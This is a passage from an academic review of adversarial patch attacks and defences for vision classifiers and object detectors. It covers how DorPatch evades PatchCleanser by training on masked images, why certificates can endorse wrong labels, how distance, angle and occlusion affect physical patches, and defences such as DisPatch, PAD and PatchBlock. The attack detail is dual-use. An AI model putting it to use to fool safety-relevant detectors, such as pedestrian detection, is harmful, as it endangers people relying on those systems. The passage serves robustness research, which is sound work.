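The comparison included LaVAN, which places one patch at a random position, and RP2, an attack first designed for road signs, which spreads sticker-like pieces over the most vulnerable parts of the image. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent with what He and colleagues call a 3% mask, which means PatchCleanser is set up to handle one patch covering up to 3% of the image. By the formula in the previous section, each mask is 69 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image and hides about 9% of it.

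| Patch budget | LaVAN, one patch | RP2, spread out | DorPatch, spread out and optimised under masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 89.1 | 56.4 | 10.2 |
| 6% | 82.8 | 25.8 | 1.2 |
| 12% | 76.2 | 16.7 | 1.0 |

Without PatchCleanser, robust accuracy was at most 6.2% under any of these attacks, so the differences in the table come almost entirely from how well each attack withstands masking.

In their conference slides, He and colleagues describe a distributed patch as "insufficient to evade PatchCleanser". This is too strong for large budgets, because RP2, which distributes its patch, made the defended classifier wrong on 83% of images at a 12% budget. Switching from LaVAN to RP2 accounts for about four fifths of the difference between LaVAN and DorPatch at that budget, and about two fifths at 3%. Spreading alone did less on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy at a 12% budget was 86.6% under LaVAN,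 42.5% under RP2 and zero under DorPatch.

RP2 also chooses its patch positions, while LaVAN does not. This is probably not the main reason for the gap on ImageNet, because LOAP, a single-patch attack that searches for a good position, gave results within about one percentage point of LaVAN's at all three budgets. The comparison is imperfect, though, because LOAP chooses only one position and RP2 chooses several.

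A square LaVAN patch covering 12% of the image is about 78 pixels wide, so a 69-pixel mask can hide at most about four fifths of it. PatchCleanser's guarantee no longer applies at that size, but robust accuracy was still 76.2%. Hiding most of a patch usually seems to be enough to stop it if the attacker has not designed the patch to work when partly covered.

Larger masks helped PatchCleanser against RP2 but not against DorPatch. He and colleagues configured it for patches covering up to 12% of the image, so each mask would have hidden about a fifth of the image. For attacks with a 6% budget, robust accuracy rose from 25.8% to 43.2% under RP2 but stayed at 1.2% under DorPatch.

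DorPatch also worked when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. With a 3% budget, the classifier gave the chosen label on 91.0% of images, with or without PatchCleanser. The earlier results on patch size suggested that dividing a patch would hurt this kind of attack most. DorPatch avoided much of that loss, but its changes to the image were more visible. Measured across all pixels, they were 3.88 times as large as when any wrong label would do.

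### Which part of the design mattered

He and colleagues removed one part of the optimisation at a time, using a 3% budget, to separate the effects of the two properties. The table shows the results in per cent. The last two columns give the share of images for which PatchCleanser certifies a wrong answer when it is set for a patch of up to 3% or up to 12%.

| Version of DorPatch | Robust accuracy, 3% mask | Certified wrong, 3% mask | Certified wrong, 12% mask |
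|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.2 | 49.8 | 38.1 |
| Without the term for even spread | 9.0 | 47.5 | 26.9 |
| Without training on covered images | 86.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nearly all of the attack's advantage over LaVAN against PatchCleanser came from training on covered images. Without that training, the attack still fooled the undefended classifier on more than 95% of images, but PatchCleanser recovered the right answer about as often as it did against LaVAN.

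Removing the term that encourages even spread had little effect, except on certified wrong answers with large masks. Training on covered images probably pushes the pieces apart even without this term, because a patch concentrated in one place would fail whenever a random mask hid it.

RP2 was not trained on covered images either, yet it reduced robust accuracy to 56.4%, compared with 86.7% for this weakened DorPatch at the same budget. One possible reason is that DorPatch keeps its changes faint, while RP2 can use any pixel values. If a mask hides some of RP2's stronger pieces, the rest may still be enough to fool the classifier. He and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also ran the comparison only at a 3% budget, so it does not show how much spreading alone would help DorPatch at 12%, where RP2 lowered robust accuracy the most.

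Much of DorPatch's success against LGS, a different kind of defence, comes from camouflage. LGS, which is included in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, smooths out abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In a test on another network with a 3% budget, robust accuracy with LGS was 99.8% under LaVAN and 35.9% under DorPatch. When He and colleagues removed the term that blends the changes into the picture, robust accuracy under DorPatch rose to 75.5%.

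An older defence called Digital Watermarking masks dense areas that strongly influence the prediction. With this defence, robust accuracy was 98.7% under LaVAN and 19.6% under DorPatch. DorPatch may have been more effective both because it has no single dense area to mask and because it can still work after being partly removed.

### Two masks at once

He and colleagues also tested PatchCleanser with two masks at a time. With a 3% budget and a 3% mask, the second mask raised robust accuracy from 10.2% to 16.3%. With a 6% budget, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 3.1%, and with the largest budget, from 1.0% to 2.4%. They label this budget 9%, but the gains they report match their one-mask results for 12%, so the label is probably a mistake.

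The test used only the first round of the two-patch defence, because running both rounds on every image would have taken too long. Including the second round, which settles conflicts between labels, might have improved the results.

Even the full version would give no guarantee against DorPatch, which can have many more than two pieces. A 3% budget allows about thirty pieces of the smallest size the attack permitted, although some may join up. If each piece needed its own mask from PatchCleanser's grid of 36, the masks would hide more than 80% of the picture. Adding masks can therefore restore the guarantee against a few patches, but not against dozens spread across the image.

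### A model the attacker has not seen

All these results are for an attacker who has the classifier's weights. He and colleagues also optimised patches on DenseNet121 and applied them to a different network, ResNet50. With a 6% budget, 45.3% of the attacks still caused an error. They suggest that optimising every feature of the patches for one model makes the patches fit that model too closely.

The researchers recommend keeping a model's weights private when no better protection is available. This would have stopped about half of the attacks in their test, which still leaves a high error rate. It also does not help a system built on a publicly available network. The test covered only one pair of networks, and the paper does not report how often patches made for one network also get past PatchCleanser on another, which is the harder task. The researchers plan to optimise patches on several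 models at once, a common way to make an attack transfer better.

### An independent test

Khalili, Park and colleagues (2025) ran DorPatch again while developing their own defence, *SuperPure*. With a 12% budget, PatchCleanser's accuracy fell from 69% on clean images to 0%, close to the 1.0% He and colleagues found at the same budget. The patch-removal defence PAD kept 39% accuracy, though it had only 48% on clean images. The stronger version of SuperPure reached 59%, but DorPatch had not been optimised against it.

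This test confirms the main result for a large budget. It does not repeat the tests at 3%, the experiments that removed parts of the design, or the count of certified wrong answers.

Khalili et al. attribute PatchCleanser's failure to the spread of the patches, because hiding part of a spread-out attack has less effect on the rest. The 3% results in He et al. do not support spread as the only explanation, because a spread-out attack that was not trained on covered images failed. The explanation is more plausible at 12%, where RP2 did well.

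In another experiment, Khalili and colleagues placed up to eight faint patches, each 32 pixels wide, on the same image. PatchCleanser's accuracy fell quickly as the number of patches rose, even though the researchers had optimised them against SuperPure, not PatchCleanser. Each added patch also increased the total area covered, which reached about 16% of a 224-by-224-pixel image with eight patches, so the experiment does not separate the effect of number from the effect of area.

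He and colleagues claim more broadly that attacks like DorPatch can evade all certified defences that assume a bounded patch, but PatchCleanser is the only certified defence for which they report results. Widely spread pieces would also break the assumptions of defences that count votes or leave out one window of features. But a defence can lose its guarantee without failing under attack, as PatchCleanser's results against a single 12% patch show.

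### What a certificate promises

He and colleagues consider certified wrong answers more dangerous than ordinary errors, because people may trust them. With a 3% budget and a 3% mask, 49.8% of attacked images kept the same wrong label under every pair of masks.

PatchCleanser's theorem applies only if at least one mask hides the whole patch. DorPatch breaks this condition, so a wrong answer on a DorPatch image does not refute the theorem. Xiang and colleagues had themselves warned that PatchCleanser becomes less robust if the defender underestimates the size or shape of the patch.

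The theorem also needs a clean image with a known correct label. Xiang and colleagues certify only labelled test images, because their check compares every prediction with the correct label. They say they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual images in everyday use. Given the correct label, the check would reject all of the 49.8%, so He and colleagues have to use the predicted label instead to count these answers as certified.

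When the check uses the predicted label, it still proves that the prediction is stable. Suppose the attacked image shows a dog and the classifier answers "cat" under every pair of masks. The theorem then applies to the attacked image with "cat" as its label, so adding one more patch within the size limit could not change the answer. The certificate is valid, but it does not show that "cat" is correct.

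### Why a user could still be misled

A deployed system does not have the correct labels, so an operator can check only whether the masked copies agree. If the image contains at most one patch within the size limit, their agreement is useful evidence, because the classifier labels at least one of the copies from clean pixels alone.

An operator can reasonably trust unanimous answers as long as the one-patch assumption holds. With DorPatch, some pieces remain visible in every masked copy, so agreement between the copies no longer depends on clean pixels. The operator cannot tell from PatchCleanser's output that the assumption has failed.

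Even with one patch, agreement between the masked copies does not prove that the label is correct. In a 2025 paper on certified detection, Zhou and colleagues consider clean images that the classifier gets wrong when a mask covers a certain area. An attacker who places a patch in that area may be able to cause a wrong answer without making the masked copies disagree. Zhou and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the classifier gives the correct label when a mask hides the patch.

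He and colleagues compare their rate of certified wrong answers with the rate at which PatchCleanser certifies clean images. On ImageNet, with the same type of network and patches of up to 3%, the rates are 49.8% for attacked images and 50.0% for clean ones. He and colleagues started with images that the classifier labelled correctly, while Xiang and colleagues counted all images. The undefended ResNet was right on about 82% of clean images, so the certified share of those is about 61%. Agreement under all pairs of masks was somewhat more common for clean images than for attacked ones, but the difference was too small to tell them apart. With a 12% budget, the attacked images passed the same check more often, at 87.1%.

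The same check would have been much more useful against RP2. RP2 caused many errors, but the wrong label stayed the same under every pair of masks on only 0.8% of images with a 3% budget and 5.5% with a 12% budget. Rejecting every image whose label varied across mask pairs would have caught more than nine in ten of RP2's errors, but it would also have rejected roughly 39% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly. Masking can therefore still detect attacks that are only spread out, even when it can no longer recover the right label.

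A stable wrong label is also harder to achieve than just any wrong label. When He and colleagues used a different optimisation method for DorPatch with a 12% budget, robust accuracy stayed at 2.5% or below, but the share of certified wrong answers fell from 87.1% to 58.0% with a 3% mask, and from 75.8% to 16.1% with a 12% mask.

### Earlier warnings and newer certificates

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) had already raised the same problem for certificates against faint changes to a whole image. One defence it attacked, randomised smoothing, labels many noisy copies of an image. The more the labels agree, the larger the certified radius, which is the largest change that the defence certifies as harmless.

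The attack makes smooth changes that are larger than the certificate covers but still look natural. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was larger for attacked images than for clean ones at all four noise levels tested, for example 0.65 compared with 0.47. On ImageNet, it was larger at only one of three levels, and only slightly. The ImageNet attacks tried just ten of the 999 possible wrong labels, which may have made them weaker.

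The certificates remain technically correct under the attack by Ghiasi and colleagues, who do not claim to invalidate them but warn against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is right. This is also the best-supported reading of the DorPatch results. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) likewise warns that calling a defence certified can give people unfamiliar with its limits a false sense of security.

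Recent work addresses part of the problem. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues give separate conditions for clean images and for images that already contain a patch, and certify an image only if it meets both. This is closer to what an operator needs. But neither *MRCert*'s default guarantee nor *CertMask*'s applies to an attack whose pieces are spread across the whole picture.

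## Viewing angle, distance, overlap and occlusion in physical settings

The masks in the previous section were digital squares of known size. Outdoors, a hand or a lamp post can hide part of an attack, the object can turn so that the attack is out of view, and every patch looks smaller from farther away. These changes affect one large patch and several small ones differently, even when the total patch area is the same.

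### How distance and angle shrink a patch

If a flat patch is W metres wide, stands d metres from the camera and faces away from it by an angle θ, its width in the image is roughly

w = f · W · cos θ / d

where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 40 cm patch at 5 metres spans 80 pixels. Four 20 cm patches have the same total area and span 40 pixels each. Turning the surface by 60 degrees halves each width, to 40 and 20 pixels, and leaves the heights as they were. Many systems also shrink the picture before the object detector runs. Reducing a frame from 1,280 to 640 pixels across would halve all these widths again.

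Both layouts cover the same number of pixels, 6,400 when seen straight on and 3,200 after the turn, but their pieces differ in size. A patch half as wide looks as small as the full-sized one does at twice the distance. If an attack needed every piece to reach a certain size in the image, dividing one patch into four would therefore halve its range. Pieces optimised together may each work at a smaller size, so a halved range is closer to a worst case than a prediction.

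### Why small pieces lose their detail first

Suppose the pattern on the 40 cm patch is made of coloured cells 1 cm across. At 5 metres, each cell is 2 pixels wide. If an attacker shrinks the whole pattern to fit a 20 cm patch, each cell is only 1 pixel wide, and after a 60-degree turn each pixel averages two neighbouring cells. Cutting the original into quarters avoids this because the cells stay 1 cm across, but each piece holds only a quarter of the pattern.

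Four small patches also have more edge than a single patch of the same total area, and pixels along the edge tend to mix the patch's colours with the background. These pixels make up about 5% of the single patch and 10% of the four small ones at 5 metres, rising to 19% and 36% at 20 metres.

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to make single patches less sensitive to this kind of averaging. Their method groups neighbouring pixels into small single-colour areas called superpixels, and optimises their borders and colours along with the attack. On pedestrian photographs, their best patch lowered the object detector's AP to 16.3, compared with 25.0 for an older patch made without superpixels. Applying the same grouping to a finished patch did not help.

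Bagley and colleagues also varied the number of superpixels. The attack was weak with fewer than about 1,000 and no stronger with more. With 1,000 superpixels, each one gets 6.4 pixels on an 80-pixel patch but only 1.6 on a 40-pixel patch. A small patch that needed as much detail as a large one would be close to the resolution limit at 5 metres and past it after a 60-degree turn. They tested only one patch at a time, so it is unclear whether several patches optimised together would each need that much detail.

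### What single-patch trials measured

Attack success does not closely follow the patch's apparent size. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) reports a trial on vehicles in which success fell from 96.5% at 1 metre to 83.5% at 5 metres. Turning the vehicle by 30 degrees either way lowered success by nearly as much, from 93.5% to about 81%. But the turn reduces a flat patch's apparent width by only 13%, while the extra distance reduces it by 80%. Turning must also lower success in other ways, perhaps by changing how the pattern reflects light or by showing the camera a different side of the vehicle.

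*Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021) simulated changes in viewing angle by distorting the patch in perspective, and in some cases the patch lost most of its effect. More recent patches tolerate wider angles. *AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to produce patches that make an object detector report a stop sign that isn't there. It adds a learned term to the text prompt that favours patches visible from the side. The team printed the patches and photographed them at one distance from 15 angles between −70 and +70 degrees. The learned term raised the average success rate across the angles and five object detectors from 28% to 52% with one way of generating patches and from 23% to 66% with another. A patch made with Brown and colleagues' 2017 method never succeeded.

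Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and tested them from 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. The screen let them swap patches without moving anything else. Their patches usually worked better than the older patch. The effect tended to weaken as distance and angle increased, but with large, irregular jumps. Some patches still worked at extreme angles. The patches failed in most cases on real people in harder poses.

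A patch can work less well very close to the camera than slightly farther away. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people wear printed posters at 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres. All five patches they compared worked best at 3 metres. One widely used older patch succeeded in 12% of frames at 1.5 metres, 59% at 3 metres and 0% at 4.5 metres. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, a 24 cm patch was more effective at 1 to 1.5 metres than at half a metre. That attack, TriPatch, uses one patch and is named for the three main parts of its loss. Patches probably work less well at very short range because they are optimised for a limited range of sizes and appear larger than any of them.

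In the most realistic of the recent pedestrian trials, from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, a phone inside a moving car filmed a person with one A4 patch on the chest. The car approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h, and the object detector missed the person for 2.3 continuous seconds, over roughly the last 4 metres. With three other patches, it missed the person for between 0.17 and 0.4 seconds. The detector reliably found the person when they held a blank sheet instead, so covering part of the body does not explain the result.

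With the example camera, an A4 sheet is 52 pixels wide at 4 metres. Each quarter would be 26 pixels wide, and would have to be 2 metres away to look as large as the whole sheet does at 4 metres. The slow speed also matters. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so its braking depends on what the model detects much earlier, when any patch looks smaller.

Small apparent size also makes defences less reliable. The same study tested PAD on high-resolution driving photographs, where pedestrians take up little of the frame. PAD often missed the patch or found only part of it, and sometimes marked buildings instead. On one collection, the share of images with a completely undetected pedestrian rose from 38% before PAD to 51% after it. Distance therefore weakens both small patches and some of the defences against them, and the net effect is hard to predict.

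### When something covers a patch

Suppose each patch has a 20% chance of being out of sight, independently of the others. A single patch is visible 80% of the time. If an attack uses n patches and needs at least m of them, the chance that enough are visible is

P = Σ C(n, k) · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patches out of n. All four of four patches are visible only 41% of the time. At least three are visible 82% of the time, and at least two 97%. Division therefore makes an attack much less reliable if every piece is essential, barely changes it if one piece can be missing, and helps clearly if two can. The average visible area is 80% in every case.

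Real obstacles do not hide patches independently, because a passer-by who covers one patch on a person's chest will probably cover its neighbours. If the same obstacle always hid all four patches together, all four would be visible 80% of the time and hidden the other 20%, so splitting one large patch into four would make no difference.

Obstacles also cover parts of patches. A lamp post that hides a vertical strip 10 cm wide, at a random position across a surface 1 metre wide, has a 50% chance of touching a single 40 cm patch. If four 20 cm patches stand in two well-separated columns, the chance of touching one of the columns is 60%, and the post then hides part of both patches in that column. In this example, dividing the patch makes damage slightly more likely but doesn't reduce the most the post can hide, which is a quarter of the total patch area in either layout.

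A patch on a person or vehicle is hidden mainly by the object itself. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) notes that several earlier attacks on person detection succeeded less often as the viewing angle grew, and that part of a patch disappears from view when the camera moves far around the person. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), the camera may catch only a distorted segment of a single patch on clothing. One solution is to put patches on several sides, or to cover the clothing with the pattern. However, a camera sees at most two upright sides of a van at once, so an attack with one patch on each of the four sides has to work with half its patch area or less.

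How well an attack survives partial covering depends heavily on how the patch was optimised. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary patches work only as a whole. When they covered a random 30% of a widely used older patch, the detector's AP for people rose from 32.9 to 74.7. AP was about 96 with a patch of random noise, so the partly covered patch kept only about a third of its effect.

Their own method divides the patch into a grid of blocks and erases a random selection of them at each optimisation step, which exposes the person underneath. The grid also shifts at random so that no group of pixels always stays together. With 30% of the patch covered, AP rose from 20.1 to 45.9, and the patch kept about two thirds of its effect. DorPatch gains its tolerance of masks in a similar way, but the patch here is a single connected square, so an attack can tolerate missing parts without using separate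 patches.

The trials with worn posters support the same conclusion. With one hand over the poster, the older patch succeeded in 2% of frames and the new one in 96%. With both hands over it, the figures were 0% and 81%. The new patch did better with one hand over it than at any of the three distances without one, so something else, such as the pose, must also have differed. The counts also favour the attacker, because a badly placed box counts as a success. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* argues that such a box would still make a car slow down.

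### When patches overlap

Patches on the same flat surface cannot hide one another, however far the surface turns. They can overlap only if they are at different depths, such as when one is on the chest and the other is on an arm held in front of it. Suppose both patches are 20 cm wide, the arm is 20 cm in front of the chest, and a distant camera straight ahead sees a 10 cm gap between the patches. As the camera moves to one side, the arm patch begins to hide the chest patch at about 27 degrees and covers it completely at about 56 degrees.

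When two patches overlap, the covered part of the rear patch contributes nothing to the attack. If two 40-by-40-pixel patches overlap by half, the camera sees 2,400 patch pixels instead of 3,200. The attack may weaken by more than the lost area alone would explain, because the front patch interrupts the pattern behind it as any other obstacle would. The formula in the section on dividing patches also stops working, because it adds up separate masks and so counts the shared pixels twice.

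Nearby patches may interfere with each other even when neither covers the other. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, left their car-park images out of the digital tests because the cars stood so close together that their patches interfered. They wanted to compare layouts without this interference, so they did not measure its strength or whether it helped the attacker.

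A patch detector may draw one box around two separate patches if the gap between them looks small enough in the image. A 10 cm gap that is 20 pixels wide at 5 metres, seen head-on, is only 2.5 pixels wide at 20 metres on a surface turned by 60 degrees. A joint box can help a defence such as Themis, which covers one suspicious region at a time and could then cover both patches at once. If the patches are further apart, a joint box hides more of the object. Two 40-pixel patches with a 120-pixel gap fill only 40% of the box around them, so blacking out the whole box also removes clean parts of the object that the model could have used.

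Merging can also distort test scores. If two 40-pixel patches are 10 pixels apart, each fills 44% of the joint box. This is below the usual 50% overlap threshold, so the patch detector is scored as missing both patches, even though its box covers them completely. None of the patch-detector tests described earlier measured how often this happens.

### Optimising over simulated views

An attacker cannot know exactly how a printed pattern will look on camera, so attackers usually use expectation over transformation, which averages over simulated views, as Brown and colleagues did for the 2017 patch. Each step of the optimisation draws some random views and adjusts the pattern to work better across them. Later work added changes in brightness, contrast and noise, and in some cases perspective and folds in cloth.

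Separate patches make the simulation harder. One camera position determines how all the patches look, so their views have to change together. A simulation that turned each patch independently would prepare the attack for scenes no camera could record, and might miss combinations of views that often occur. Random covering, as used in DorPatch and the block method of Cheng and colleagues, in effect simulates another kind of view.

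A patch can have a good average success rate and still fail completely at some angles. One that always works from the front and never from the side has the same average as one that works half the time from both. The result also depends on which views the simulation includes. When Ji and colleagues optimised pixels directly over simulated angles, the patch did well at those angles and on the object detectors used in optimisation, but poorly on others.

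More variety does not always help either. Woo and Lee added rain, fog, snow and other weather to their simulated views and concluded that it did not necessarily improve the patches, but their two measures gave opposite results. In every comparison, patches made without weather caused a larger fall in the object detector's confidence that something was there, even on images with simulated weather, while patches made with weather were stronger by mAP.

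### Physical tests with several patches

Physical tests of several patches are hard to find, especially ones that hold the total area constant. The best-known early example is RP2, which put separate black-and-white stickers on road signs. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a trial in which a car drove towards such a sign from 76 metres away at up to 32 km/h. The accuracy of two classifiers fell markedly as the car approached. At 76 metres, the example camera would show a 75 cm sign about 10 pixels wide and a 10 cm sticker little more than 1 pixel wide, so the stickers can have had little effect at first. Large blocks of black and white also survive blur better than fine patterns. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, and it does not show what effect one sticker of the same total area would have had.

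He et al. also tested printed DorPatch patches against PatchCleanser. They printed two pictures of street signs on photographic paper, stuck them to a wall and attached the patches, which covered 12% of each picture. They filmed the pictures from 0.4 and 0.7 metres, at angles of up to 30 degrees and under different lighting. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent over 1,000 frames for three settings of PatchCleanser.

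| PatchCleanser | No attack | One inconspicuous patch | DorPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 100.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Set for a 3% patch | 100.0 | 91.4 | 2.4 |
| Set for a 6% patch | 100.0 | 90.4 | 1.4 |
| Set for a 12% patch | 100.0 | 66.4 | 2.1 |

The attack clearly survived printing and filming, but the 1,000 frames show only two pictures, so they are weak evidence of how often it would work on others. The researchers also cropped each frame to suit the distance, which kept the picture at a similar size and largely removed the effect of moving the camera. The picture and the patches were flat and turned together, and no real object blocked the view. The trial therefore tested DorPatch's resistance to being covered only against PatchCleanser's digital masks.

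The 66.4% for the single patch is surprising because He and colleagues chose pictures that PatchCleanser could certify, so no single patch within the size limit should have changed the answer in digital form. But a certificate applies only to the exact image that was checked, and every photograph of a print is a new image. The patch may also have filled slightly more than 12% of some frames.

Recent trials with single patches covered wider conditions:

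| Trial | Patch | Distance | Sideways angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Many pieces on a printed picture | 0.4 and 0.7 m | Up to 30° |
| Ji and colleagues | One printed patch | One fixed distance | Up to 70° |
| Bagley and colleagues | One patch on a screen | 2 to 9 m | Up to 45° |
| *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* | One A4 sheet on a person | 20 m down to contact | Straight on |
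| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | One 24 cm patch on a person | 0.5 to 1.5 m | Up to 30° |

The attacks had different aims and targeted different models, so their success rates are not comparable. Most of the single-patch trials were also easier in one respect, because the models had no defence.

For infrared cameras, *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) compares patches worn by pedestrians to infrared clothing. The patches worked better from the front, and about equally well at distances of 3 to 6 metres. This comparison does not test one patch against several smaller patches with the same total area.

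Attacks on overhead cameras must work at much greater distances. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a printed patch about 1.2 metres square on the roof of a Jeep had no apparent effect in drone footage. The researchers found no frame in which their patches worked as intended, but said a mistake in their set-up might be the cause.

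Woo and Lee come closest to a physical comparison of one patch with several. They tried to hide cars from YOLOv3 with either one patch on the roof or three long strips on the ground around each car. In digital tests, the strips lowered the model's confidence that an object was present by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for the roof patch. The roof patch lowered mAP slightly more, from 56.2 to 6.0, compared with 7.5 for the strips. Much of the drop in mAP comes from simply covering part of the scene, since random patterns lowered it to 20.0 on the roof and 27.3 on the ground.

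Outdoors, they filmed from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. The roof patch held up better than the strips, reducing the model's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being consistently visible. The strips had nearly twice the printed area, about 1.9 square metres against 1.0 for the roof patch. But each strip was only 20 cm wide, which would be 5 pixels in the example camera at 40 metres and about 3 at 60, while the roof patch would be at least 21 and 14 pixels wide. The result is what we would expect if narrow pieces lose detail, but the effect of dividing the patch cannot be isolated because position and shape changed along with the number of patches.

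## Defences that do not assume a number or size of patches

On a street, a defender cannot know in advance how many patches a camera will see or how large they will look. The multi-mask certificates described earlier need an upper limit on both. SpaNN needs neither limit, but it only detects attacks. Several other defences try to restore the right answer without such limits, either by treating every part of the image alike or by training the attacked model on many patches. Most still have a setting that acts as a hidden limit, such as the share of pixels to blur. Their developers tested only some of these defences on images with more than one patch.

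### Redrawing the whole image

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that redraws the entire image, so it doesn't have to find the patches first. The defence, DisPatch, uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic pictures and here fills in missing areas from what surrounds them. DisPatch lays a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells over the image. The model fills in the black cells from the white ones, then the white cells from the black ones, and the filled-in cells together make a complete new image.

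Redrawing also damages real objects, so DisPatch keeps most of the original. For each pixel it calculates

D = ‖I − Ĩ‖

where I is the pixel's original colour and Ĩ its redrawn colour. It smooths these differences and sorts them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that splits numbers around two averages. DisPatch then replaces the pixels in the group with the larger differences, which should lie mostly on patches.

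None of these steps counts or measures patches. But k-means always produces two groups, so DisPatch replaces some pixels in every image, including clean ones. The threshold between the groups also varies by image, because it lies halfway between their averages. Suppose most pixels are clean and differ by about 0.05, while pixels on a faint patch differ by 0.2. The threshold is then near 0.125, and DisPatch replaces the patch. If the image also has an equally large patch whose pixels differ by 0.65, the threshold rises to about 0.35 and DisPatch leaves the faint patch in place. Ma and colleagues used the same pattern throughout each image, so their tests would not show this effect.

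Cell size matters too. With 16 cells per side, mAP fell by up to 5 points because some cells covered whole small objects. With 64 cells per side, mAP fell from 90.3 to 74.7 on YOLOv3 under one attack, and all three object detectors did worse on clean images than with no defence.

In the main test, Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in the INRIA photographs, and most of the images contained more than one patch. The table gives mAP averaged over three attacks and three object detectors (two for ObjectSeeker).

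| Defence | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 68.6 |
| ObjectSeeker | 90.1 | 49.7 |
| SAC | 92.4 | 70.1 |
| NutNet | 94.3 | 81.2 |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 83.4 |
| PAD | 93.9 | 87.2 |
| DisPatch | 95.1 | 89.3 |

Ma and colleagues attribute ObjectSeeker's low score to its assumption of one patch per image. That assumption can't fully explain the score, because the same two object detectors averaged 70.4 under attack with no defence.

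DisPatch can evidently repair several places in one image. But each person had only one patch, and Ma and colleagues did not test different numbers of patches with the same total area. When they increased the patch height from 0.2 to 0.3 of the diagonal of the person's box, mAP fell below 10 without a defence but stayed above 60 with DisPatch.

The tests on appearing attacks used 873 photographs from the APRICOT collection, each with one printed patch. DisPatch lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks from 42.4% to 24.8%, about the same result as NutNet. PAD lowered it only to 33.8%. It painted the patches black, and some object detectors then reported the black shapes as objects.

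DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, about ten times too slow for video at 30 frames a second. Ma and colleagues suggest using it on recorded surveillance footage.

In the adaptive test of DisPatch, the attacker also penalised the difference between a patch and its redrawn version, so that DisPatch would leave the patch in place. With DisPatch, mAP on YOLOv3 stayed above 90 for one type of patch at every weighting of the penalty. The penalty mostly weakened the attack, since mAP without a defence rose from 49.8 to 76.1 at the lowest weighting and 85.7 at the highest. Fooling the detector and reducing the difference required conflicting changes to the pixels at almost every step.

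This is good evidence that the defence works against that particular attack. However, even the lowest weighting reduced the attack's effect by almost two thirds, so a lower one might have given the attacker a better compromise. The test also optimised a single pattern rather than several patches that could produce the effect together.

### Comparing regions with their surroundings

A defence can also judge each region separately and remove as many as look wrong. *PAD* (2024) uses two properties for this. Semantic independence means that a patch's content has little to do with the scene around it. Spatial heterogeneity means that its image quality differs from the rest of the picture, which shows up when PAD compresses the image. PAD measures the first property by mutual information,

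I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where p(x, y) is how often pixel values x and y occur together in two regions, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs on its own. The result is zero if the values in one region give no information about those in the other.

Image quality was the better clue for digital patches, but content was better for printed ones, because the camera records the patch and the scene together and gives them similar quality. Using both clues made the results more consistent.

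PAD came second in the test by Ma and colleagues, which is the best evidence that it works against several patches. It became less effective as the patches grew. It also altered the clean parts of images nearly three times as much as DisPatch, measured by mean squared error, although this did not lower mAP on clean images.

PAD's main drawback is speed. It took more than a minute per image in that test, even longer than in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Mutual information is slow to compute because it needs a count for every pair of values. With 256 grey levels, it needs 65,536 counts, whereas entropy needs only 256.

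*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to small computers in vehicles and cameras. It slides a 50-pixel window across the image and compares each window only with its neighbours, which cuts the time for this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds. It then scores the windows with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the windows into groups. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits. PatchBlock rebuilds the most unusual 1% of windows from their strongest components, keeping 85% to 90% of the information, and puts them back in the image.

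The window and the 1% limit could both make the defence less effective against divided patches. As with the search windows in Themis and Jedi, a small patch fills less of the window and may stand out less. All the patches share the same 1%, so if the highest-scoring windows all lie on one patch, the others remain unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test for either effect.

Against the 2017 patch by Brown and colleagues, PatchBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean images. It took from 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop to 0.32 seconds on the smallest device. Person detection took up to 1.4 seconds.

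The evidence on multiple patches comes from CASIA, a collection of footage of people walking, in which some frames had more than one patch. On CASIA, PatchBlock raised YOLOv4's score from 17.07% to 100%, which matches a rise from 7 to 41 out of 41. On INRIA, it raised the score from 14.28% to 92.86%, which matches a rise from 2 to 13 out of 14. The tests may therefore have covered very few people.

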